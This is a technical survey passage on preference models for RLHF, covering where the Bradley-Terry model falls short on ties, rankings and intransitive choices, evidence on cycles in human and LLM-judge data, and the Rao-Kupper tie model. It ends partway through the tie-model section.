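# Alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model of human preferences: ties, rankings and intransitive choices

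## Preference models in RLHF and what Bradley-Terry assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good manners, because raters who could not define a good answer can usually still say which of two answers is better. Most versions of RLHF turn these comparisons into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players and sports teams. It gives each response a single score, and the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Raters sometimes call two responses equally good or make intransitive choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and the Bradley-Terry model accounts for neither. Researchers have built models that allow for ties, for intransitive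 choices, or for whole rankings in place of pairs. Whether using one of these changes the finished language model depends on the training objective as well as the data.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater typically sees a prompt with two responses and marks a point on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two common layouts. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Developers usually keep only the direction of the preference and discard its strength. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength to set a margin by which the better response had to outscore the other, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. OpenAI's InstructGPT project asked raters to rank four to nine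 responses at once, then split each ranking into its 6 to 36 pairs. In most of the popular open datasets, the rater is now a strong language model rather than a person.

A preference model is any function that gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to another for the same prompt. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the standard one to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of response y₁ is e to the power r₁, this becomes

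P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) also give a psychological interpretation in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. In this interpretation, the rater perceives each response's true reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the logistic formula follows exactly.

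In RLHF a neural network supplies the scores. This reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which reads the prompt x and a response y and puts out a single number r(x, y). When the rater chose y₁ over y₂, the loss on that comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Minimizing the average loss over the dataset is maximum-likelihood estimation of the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a gradient equal in size to the probability that the model gives to the rejected response, so the gradient is only 0.12 when the preferred response already scores 2 higher. The data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to that prompt leaves every probability unchanged.

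### From the reward model to a policy

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. Developers want it to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference policy π₀, usually the same model before RLHF, because the reward model is only accurate on the kind of text it has met. The standard objective, for one prompt, is to maximize

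E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E is the average over responses drawn from π, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly π is penalized for differing from π₀.

This problem has an exact solution. Let Z(x) be the sum of π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and define

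π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes π* a probability distribution. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

The size of a score gap matters, not just its sign, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of y₁ against y₂ by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). A preference probability of 0.88 corresponds to a gap of 2, which makes this factor about 7 when β is 1 and about 485 million when β is 0.1. Nobody can sum Z(x) over all possible texts, so developers approach the optimum with reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization).

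Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the reinforcement learning. They solved the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of two rewards, so the term cancels, and the policy itself can take the reward model's place in the loss. When the rater chose y₁ over y₂, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

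−log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))).

Training then needs only a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no fresh samples. Lambert reports that DPO produced slightly lower quality than reinforcement learning in several studies, but developers still use it widely because it is simple. Because DPO relies on this cancellation, it takes on every Bradley-Terry assumption about the raters. The substitution also cannot be made with a preference model that doesn't give each response a score.

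### What the formula requires of the probabilities

Under Bradley-Terry, if raters prefer one response to another with probability p, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) equal the difference between the responses' scores, r₁ − r₂. These differences add, so the log-odds for A over C must be the sum of those for A over B and B over C. Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability 0.88, and B to C with the same probability. Each preference has odds of about 7.3 to 1. The odds multiply to about 54 to 1, so the model must predict a probability of about 0.98 for A over C. If raters actually choose A over C 88% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

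The preference matrix, a table of the preference probabilities (or their log-odds) for every pair of responses to a prompt, shows how large this restriction is. As Fang and colleagues point out, a matrix for n responses has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while Bradley-Terry has n − 1 free scores. For ten responses, 9 scores determine all 45 probabilities. Having so few parameters is also the model's attraction, since raters don't have to compare most of the pairs.

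Bradley-Terry also gives a response the same score in every comparison. A fixed score cannot represent raters who judge mainly on accuracy when one answer contains an error and mainly on tone when both are correct, because their criterion depends on which answers are being compared.

Bradley-Terry leaves no probability for ties, because the probabilities of the two possible wins already sum to one: σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. Equal scores mean that each response is expected to win half the time, not that the two are tied. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead starts from three probabilities, for a win, a loss and a tie, that sum to one.

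Psychologists and economists have long used looser conditions, called stochastic transitivity. Each applies when A beats B and B beats C, both with probability at least 0.5. The conditions differ in how likely A must then be to beat C. The definitions below follow Cattelan (2012), *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, with an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.8.

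| Condition | Probability that A beats C | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 | 0.5 or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the two | 0.6 or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the two | 0.8 or more |
| Bradley-Terry | fixed by adding the log-odds | 0.86 |

Bradley-Terry implies strong stochastic transitivity, and with it the other two conditions, because the score gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B and C. The strong condition does not imply Bradley-Terry, since a probability of 0.8 for A over C would satisfy the condition but contradict the model. The strong condition also doesn't require a logistic curve. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses normally distributed noise, but it also gives each item one score and satisfies the condition. If the probabilities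 of preferring A to B and B to C are both 0.88, Thurstone's model gives 0.99 for A over C, while Bradley-Terry gives 0.98.

If A beats C with probability 0.7 in the example, the strong condition fails, but A, B, C is still the right order and only the strengths are wrong. A failure of the weak condition is worse because it leaves no order for the scores to represent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) observes that weak stochastic transitivity is ordinary transitivity of the relation "chosen at least half the time", and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns that the results of a Bradley-Terry analysis become difficult to interpret without it. A model could assume only the weak condition, but *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that neither the weak nor the moderate condition restricts the matrix enough for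 meaningful estimation, whereas under the strong condition the error shrinks as the number of items grows.

### Indifference, inability to compare and random error

An even split between two responses can have several causes, and one of the founding experiments of RLHF handled them separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and could prefer one, call them equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers split the label equally between clips rated equally good and excluded pairs that a rater could not compare. To account for mistakes, they assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.

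The Bradley-Terry loss can include a tie by counting it as half a win for each response, and the loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal. But the loss is the same whether a hundred raters all see no difference or split 50 to 50 with strong feelings on both sides. Either response is acceptable in the first case, but each one disappoints half the raters in the second.

If 10% of answers are random, the probability of a preference becomes 0.9 · σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05, which never rises above 0.95. If A is then preferred to B with probability 0.88, and B to C with the same probability, A is preferred to C with probability 0.94 instead of the 0.98 expected under Bradley-Terry. Random answers alone can therefore stop log-odds from adding up across pairs. They cannot reverse a majority, because the probability still rises with the score gap and is still 0.5 when the scores are equal.

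It takes repeated comparisons to tell a cyclic preference from noise, because single answers can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) by chance. If three responses are equally good and a rater who must choose flips a coin for each pair, two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Even when the true probabilities of choosing the better response are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, about 3% of triples form a cycle. Blank answers also need care, because only some of them reflect a rater's preferences. In a survey of 303 Vienna students that Cattelan uses as an example, 26 gave no answer because they had no preference between studying in London and in Paris, while 91 accidentally skipped the question about Paris and Milan.

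### Cycles in one person and in a group

One person's preferences can form a stable cycle when the responses differ in several respects and, as Cattelan puts it, different aspects prevail in different comparisons. For example, a rater might judge accuracy, brevity and tone, and pick whichever response is better on two of the three. If the responses rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on brevity and C > A > B on tone, the rater will always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

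A group can produce the same circle although none of its members does. Replace the three criteria with three people:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana, Ben and Chloe each have consistent preferences. But Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle, with a probability of 2/3 at each step. The cycle remains even if their choices are noisy. If each person follows Bradley-Terry exactly, with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for their best, middle and worst response, the average probability at each step is 0.59. The group violates the assumption that one set of scores fits everyone.

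When fitted to an equal number of comparisons of each pair, a single Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate (Borda score). A, B and C have equal average win rates, so the model gives them the same score and does not distinguish a three-way disagreement from indifference.

The two kinds of cycle need different remedies. Separate scores for Ana, Ben and Chloe would describe the group completely, but no set of scores can describe the rater with three criteria. Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases, because one person who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three, produces the same matrix as the group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related formal result that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

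### What each family of alternatives relaxes

Tie models, such as the classic ones by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), add a third outcome but keep one score per response, so strong stochastic transitivity still holds if each tie counts as half a win. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings: the rater picks the best response, then the best of the rest, each time with probability proportional to strength. It still assumes transitivity and excludes ties, because every response has a single score and every ranking is strict. With two responses, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lists it among the models that cannot represent cycles. Mixture models apply Bradley-Terry within each group of raters but let scores differ between groups. Models of a general preference matrix drop the assumption that log-odds add across comparisons. One of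 them, the General Preference embedding Model (GPM), represents each response by a vector instead of one number, so it can represent a cycle, but it has no separate outcome for ties. Training toward a Nash policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time, changes the objective, because a cycle has no best response.

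## How often ties and cycles occur in preference data

The more often judgments break the Bradley-Terry assumptions, the more useful a richer preference model can be. People who compare chatbots declare a tie in at least a fifth of their votes. Cycles are much harder to count than ties, because someone has to compare all three pairs among the same three responses, preferably several times. Psychologists have disagreed for decades over whether even one person's choices form stable cycles, and researchers now disagree in much the same way about language models.

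### Tversky's experiments and their reanalysis

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked Harvard students to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

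Tversky asked students to choose between pairs of gambles, labeled a to e, showing the chance of winning as a shaded part of a circle and the prize in figures. From a to e, the prize fell and the chance of winning rose. Neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to win, so he expected students to choose the larger prize, preferring a to b, b to c and so on. The difference in chances between a and e was easy to see, so he expected students to prefer e to a, which completes the cycle. After a preliminary session with 18 students, he kept the eight whose choices showed signs of intransitivity. Each judged every pair 20 times over several weeks, and most showed the predicted pattern. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants rated on intellect, emotional stability and social skill, and some of their choices again formed cycles.

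Because Tversky picked his subjects for their intransitivity, his experiments cannot show how often people in general are intransitive. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne later argued in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985) that his significance test rejected transitivity too readily. With a corrected test, only one of the eight students clearly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

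Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober went further in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argued that even a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not prove that a person has intransitive preferences. A student might rank the gambles by prize at one moment and by odds at another, with a perfectly transitive order each time. Such a mixture can produce a cycle in the averages, just as a group of consistent people can, but only a weak one. No transitive order puts A above B, B above C and C above A all at once, so each order satisfies at most two of the three. The three probabilities around the cycle therefore add up to at most 2:

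P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

A cycle with a probability of 2/3 at every step is exactly at this limit, and one with 0.8 exceeds it. Regenwetter and his coauthors reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice in people and animals, and found that many of the datasets fit a mixture of transitive orders.

The distinction matters less for reward modeling than for psychology. If the averages form a cycle, no single score per response can reproduce them, whether or not each rater's preferences are transitive. But the work on Tversky's data sets a standard of evidence that few studies of language models meet: repeated choices by the same judge, a test that allows for chance, and a check on whether a mix of transitive orders would explain the result.

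### Ties in votes on chatbots

The largest public source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 models up to September 2024, of which 20.4% are ties. In a smaller public release of 57,477 Arena votes, about 31% are ties. Part of any such difference can come from how ties are counted, because the site has let voters call two answers equally good or equally bad, and a voter who rejects both answers has not necessarily judged them equally far from acceptable.

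Annotation projects that offer raters a "no difference" option could supply a second estimate, but few publish how often raters choose it. Developers usually release each comparison as a preferred answer and a rejected one, so outsiders cannot count the ties.

AI judges, which now label most open preference data, rarely declare a tie even when it is the right answer. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote responses that followed every formatting rule in a prompt, then rewrote each one to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without breaking the rules. They told four Llama and Qwen models to judge only whether the responses followed the format, so the two versions were equal by design. The judges declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of direct comparisons, but gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when they rated each one separately from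 1 to 7. A low tie rate in AI-labeled data may therefore come from asking judges to compare responses directly, not from real differences between the responses.

### Cycles among human judges

Almost no studies have directly counted cycles in people's judgments of chatbot responses. Chatbot Arena's votes can't show cycles among responses, because each vote compares two answers to a visitor's own prompt, and nobody compares either answer with a third. Raters who rank several responses at once, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, can't express a cycle, since every ranking is transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but the preferences from its largest source are inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. These preferences can't form a cycle either, because each answer has a single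 vote count. Researchers who want to test models of cyclic preferences often build the cycles into the data.

Arena votes can be pooled over prompts and voters to look for cycles between whole models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses about 33,000 early Arena conversations. GPT-4 beat each of the other selected models more than half the time, which makes it a Condorcet winner. But among weaker models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy violated weak stochastic transitivity. The evidence for this cycle is thin. The dataset covers 20 models, so an average pair has about 170 votes. Chance can shift a win rate based on that many votes by four percentage points or more in either direction, so a reversal close to 50% could easily be luck.

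*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) includes a better test. It uses 15,001 votes without ties from the release of 57,477, covering 32 models and 74 pairs of models. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these votes and used it to generate 2,000 artificial datasets of the same size, in which any departure from the model is due to chance. The real votes departed further from the model than 99.3% of the artificial datasets did. Bradley-Terry is therefore probably wrong for these votes, but the test does not count cycles, because log-odds can fail to add up even when every majority agrees with one order. The researchers also warn that pooling votes across prompts and annotators can itself create cyclic patterns. For example, one model might win on coding prompts and lose on poetry without any voter being inconsistent about a single response.

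The source of the votes also seems to matter. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) compares votes from Chatbot Arena with votes collected inside working apps. The researchers gave each model two numbers, u and v, in a formula that reduces to Bradley-Terry when every v equals 1. The v values were close to 1 for the app votes but more spread out for Chatbot Arena, and that spread makes cycles possible. The researchers conclude that Bradley-Terry rankings are more reliable for the app data. However, the two platforms host different models and prompts, so the difference may not come from the voters.

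### Cycles among AI judges

AI judges are easier to study, because a researcher can ask the same judge about every pair of answers to the same prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a language model compares other models' answers. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities of preferring each answer.

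Xu and colleagues measured intransitivity in two ways. The first is the percentage of prompts on which the judge's preferences among three models' answers violate transitivity. This measure ignores the size of a violation. If the judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, a probability of 0.49 for A over C counts the same as a probability of 0. The second measure accounts for size. It compares the judge's probability for each pair with the one Bradley-Terry would predict from the other two pairs, by adding log-odds, and averages the distance over the three pairs. The score is zero only when the judge fits Bradley-Terry exactly, so it also picks up departures that involve no cycle.

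They chose four trios of models, with large or small gaps in quality between neighbors.

| Gap from A to B, and from B to C | Intransitive prompts, GPT-4-Turbo | Intransitive prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large, small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small, large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Small, small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 32 of the 805 prompts when the models were far apart and on 68 when all three were close. The distance score also rose, from 0.112 to 0.143. Each row comes from a single trio, but the researchers found the same pattern across trios from all 20 models in their study. GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on more than a fifth of prompts whatever the gap. Coin flips would give 25%, so it did little better than chance by this measure.

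Much of the intransitivity came from position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it appears first or second. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if A comes before B, B before C and C before A. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of prompts had at least one comparison whose result changed when the researchers swapped the answers. For GPT-4-Turbo, intransitivity grew with the strength of the bias, but some remained even on prompts where swapping the answers changed no verdict. Xu and colleagues therefore believe that the judge's criteria also shift from pair to pair.

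Averaging over both presentation orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair once in a random order, but it slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Once the position bias cancels out, a weak judge has probabilities near 0.5, so tiny differences decide which option it prefers in each pair. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made intransitive preferences more common, as did letting it declare ties.

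Almost none of this intransitivity remained after averaging over prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models in the average win rates from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, only log-odds that failed to add up. For instance, GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such gaps were enough to change the rankings on leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent was used. The researchers instead played every model against every other and fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the results. Its ranking agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena's, with a correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%.

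Jahan and colleagues found rates in the same range for three other judges on long answers. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. The study counted a cycle when, among three answers to one question, the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. It set aside trios as untestable when one answer had already won both of its comparisons, since the remaining pair cannot then complete a cycle. If the percentages exclude those trios, the rates will be higher than those of Xu and colleagues for an equally consistent judge. Transitivity is evidently a poor guide to whether a judge agrees with people. All three judges predicted human preferences with accuracies between 68% and 70%, even though Gemini 2.5 produced cycles three times as often as GPT-4o.

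Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge, Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The rate was 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. When they asked only about instruction following, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%, perhaps because the criteria shift less when the question is narrower.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it counts responses rather than trios and mixes cycles with ties. The paper draws an arrow between every two responses to a prompt, pointing from the loser to the winner, or in both directions if the verdict changes with the order of presentation. A response counts as intransitive if it belongs to a group of three or more in which the arrows lead from each member to every other, directly or through other members,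 unless all of them are tied. If A beats B but the judge cannot separate either of them from C, all three responses count, although there is no cycle of strict preferences. A model with one score per response and a threshold for noticing differences would produce the same pattern.

### Why some cycle is almost certain among many responses

Even a cycle rate of a few percent per trio can produce several cycles in a small set of responses. Ten responses contain 120 trios, so a rate of 4% would give nearly five cycles on average. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) formalized this observation as a theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They require only that a reward function give y₁ a higher reward than y₂ whenever a majority prefers y₁. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so the result covers every model that gives each response a single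 score, including Bradley-Terry.

If no pair is exactly tied, such a reward function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle would require r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any rewards that decrease along that order will work.

Checking sets of three responses is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Suppose that in a longer cycle the majority prefers y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃. If the majority also prefers y₃ to y₁, these three responses already form a cycle. If it prefers y₁ to y₃, dropping y₂ leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three.

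The second part of the theorem concerns probability. Suppose that m raters, at least three of them, each rank n responses, and that every ranking is equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple case shows why the probability of having no cycle shrinks so fast. Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. Now divide the n responses into separate trios. Random rankings make the trios independent, so the chance that all of them escape is (17/18)^(n/3). That is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The true chance of having no cycle is lower still, because this calculation ignores all the overlapping trios.

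Raters presumably don't rank responses at random, so Liu and colleagues also prove the result for rankings drawn from the Plackett-Luce process, which they call the Luce model. The responses' strengths may differ as long as they stay between two fixed positive limits. The same formula holds, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

Because Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry for any two responses, the population has no cycles. Cycles appear because a small panel of raters represents the population imperfectly. They are most likely among responses of similar strength, and for a fixed set of unequal responses they become rarer as the panel grows. For three responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0, a panel of three raters has a cycle about once in 3,700 times, compared with once in 18 when the scores are equal. A reward model fitted to enough raters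 would therefore represent the population perfectly in the setting Liu and colleagues study, although they conclude that reward models cannot faithfully represent human preferences.

Their assumption about rankings can be tested, because it implies that pooled votes follow Bradley-Terry. The Chatbot Arena votes in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* depart from Bradley-Terry by more than chance would explain. Plackett-Luce relies on Luce's axiom, which states that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that one source of the departure is that this axiom fails for related models, such as two versions from the same developer. Correcting for this barely changes the Arena leaderboard, partly because 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The average model moves by 2.2 points on the site's Elo scale, and the largest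 move is 8. There is less reason to expect a small effect in RLHF, because the responses being compared often come from a single policy and are all closely related.

Real raters don't rank responses at random, so cycles can be rarer or more common than the assumption predicts. Raters who share clear standards will agree far more than random rankings suggest, which makes cycles rarer. But raters who fall into camps, like Ana, Ben and Chloe in the earlier example, can produce cycles that persist however many raters are added. Liu and colleagues drew random proportions of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws gave a majority cycle. This gives a rough sense of how many possible splits of opinion produce cycles, but real opinions are not random draws either, so it is weak evidence of how often actual raters split in this way.

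### Cycles as signal

One response to observed cycles is to model them. Liu and colleagues recommend this on the basis of their theorem, by learning the probability for each pair directly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, provide more direct evidence, though from the choices of language models rather than people. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about runaway cars, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They asked each question in four wordings and both orders.

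In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues tested whether chance could explain such cases by comparing the average violation of strong stochastic transitivity with what a single noisy ordering would produce. The violations were too large for chance to explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. When the researchers held the wording and order of presentation fixed, the violations were significant in every combination, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that a language model reflects the views of many writers and annotators, and that different views determine different answers. A mixture of several transitive orderings often predicted held-out choices better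 than a single ordering.

This is stronger evidence than a count of single-answer cycles, but it has two limitations. First, violations of strong stochastic transitivity need not be cycles, and the test does not show how many are. Second, the violations also occurred on the factual tasks. The fitted mixture needed almost five orderings to describe how OLMo 3 7B compares city populations, although only one ordering is correct. It needed one ordering for Gemma 4 31B. Several stable orderings can reflect several systematic mistakes, which a policy should not preserve.

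### Cycles as noise

The other approach is to clean the data, as Yu and colleagues do in the ELSPR study. Within each group of responses whose comparisons form cycles, they rank the responses by number of comparisons won and discard the judgments that disagree with that ranking. This removed about 20% of the training data that Qwen2.5-Max had labeled. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on the cleaned data rather than the full data, the share of responses in these intransitive groups fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. Discarding a random 20% instead had little effect.

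Training a judge only on consistent verdicts should make it more consistent, but its accuracy matters more. Its agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four more correct answers on the test's roughly 650 questions. The filter seems to have removed contradictions without removing much that people cared about, but it barely helped the judge predict their choices.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They began with 40 million preference pairs and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the 26 million that passed. Human annotators verified a small core of the data using search engines and other tools. For the rest, the researchers relied on agreement with reward models trained on the earlier data and on the judgments of language models given similar human-labeled examples.

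Filtering pairs by agreement with a reward model tends to remove cycles, even though it does not look for them. Any reward model must disagree with at least one pair in a cycle, so the pairs that agree with it cannot form one. Filtering therefore makes the data look more consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, whether or not the raters' preferences were.

The results suggest that most of the discarded labels were mistakes. In an experiment with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the initial model, while adding filtered pairs kept improving it. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and a version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed averaged 88.6. Reversing the labels should not have helped if they had been uninformative.

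These benchmarks, however, mostly reward agreement with one accepted answer. Several test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, where a dissenting label is usually an error, and the tests of general preference count one response in each pair as correct. Suppose that a third of raters consistently prefer shorter answers. A filter that discards or reverses their labels would raise the score on such a benchmark, just as it would if those raters had clicked the wrong button. To tell a consistent preference from a mistake, a developer would have to ask the same raters the same question again before discarding their labels, and neither ELSPR nor Skywork-Reward-V2 does this.

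## Probability models with a tie outcome

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties their own probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one in 1967, and Roger Davidson published the other in 1970. Their different formulas reflect two ideas from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. According to *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018), Luce proposed two theories in the late 1950s about people's imperfect ability to tell options apart. In one, people fail to notice differences below a threshold. The other is a rule about the odds of choosing one option over another.

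### Differences too small to notice

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive: if someone is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, they are also indifferent between A and C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) dropped this assumption. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's best-known example, in which someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person is offered 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, so the person is indifferent between each cup and the next, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

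Luce's name for this pattern of preferences is a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that the preferences among a finite set of options form a semiorder exactly when a score u for each option and a fixed threshold δ can reproduce them:

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

If the threshold is a fifth of a cube, the coffee drinker is indifferent between cups 0 and 15 and between cups 15 and 30, but prefers cup 0 to cup 30. Preferences cannot form a cycle, because the preferred option always scores at least δ higher than the other. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, no fourth response can tie with both A and C, because their scores are more than 2δ apart.

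In a model with a threshold, a tie therefore shows only that two rewards are close. If a reward model instead treats every tie as a sign of equal rewards, the 400 ties between neighboring cups force the first and last cups to have the same reward.

### The Rao-Kupper model

A rater who followed a semiorder would give the same verdict on the same pair every time, which real raters don't. Rao and Kupper applied the threshold to a noisy difference instead. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rao and Kupper thought a judge who can't perceive a small difference should be able to declare a tie, and that a model without ties wastes the information in those answers.

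In the noise interpretation of Bradley-Terry, the rater picks y₁ if the perceived difference r₁ − r₂ + ε is positive, where the noise ε follows the logistic distribution. Under Rao-Kupper, the rater picks y₁ only if the perceived difference is above a threshold η, picks y₂ only if it is below −η, and otherwise declares a tie. The probability that r₁ − r₂ + ε exceeds η is σ(r₁ − r₂ − η). With strengths λ = e^r and θ = e^η, the three probabilities are

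P(y₁ wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂ − η) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + θλ₂),

P(y₂ wins) = σ(r₂ − r₁ − η) = λ₂ / (λ₂ + θλ₁),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λ₁λ₂ / ((λ₁ + θλ₂)(λ₂ + θλ₁)).

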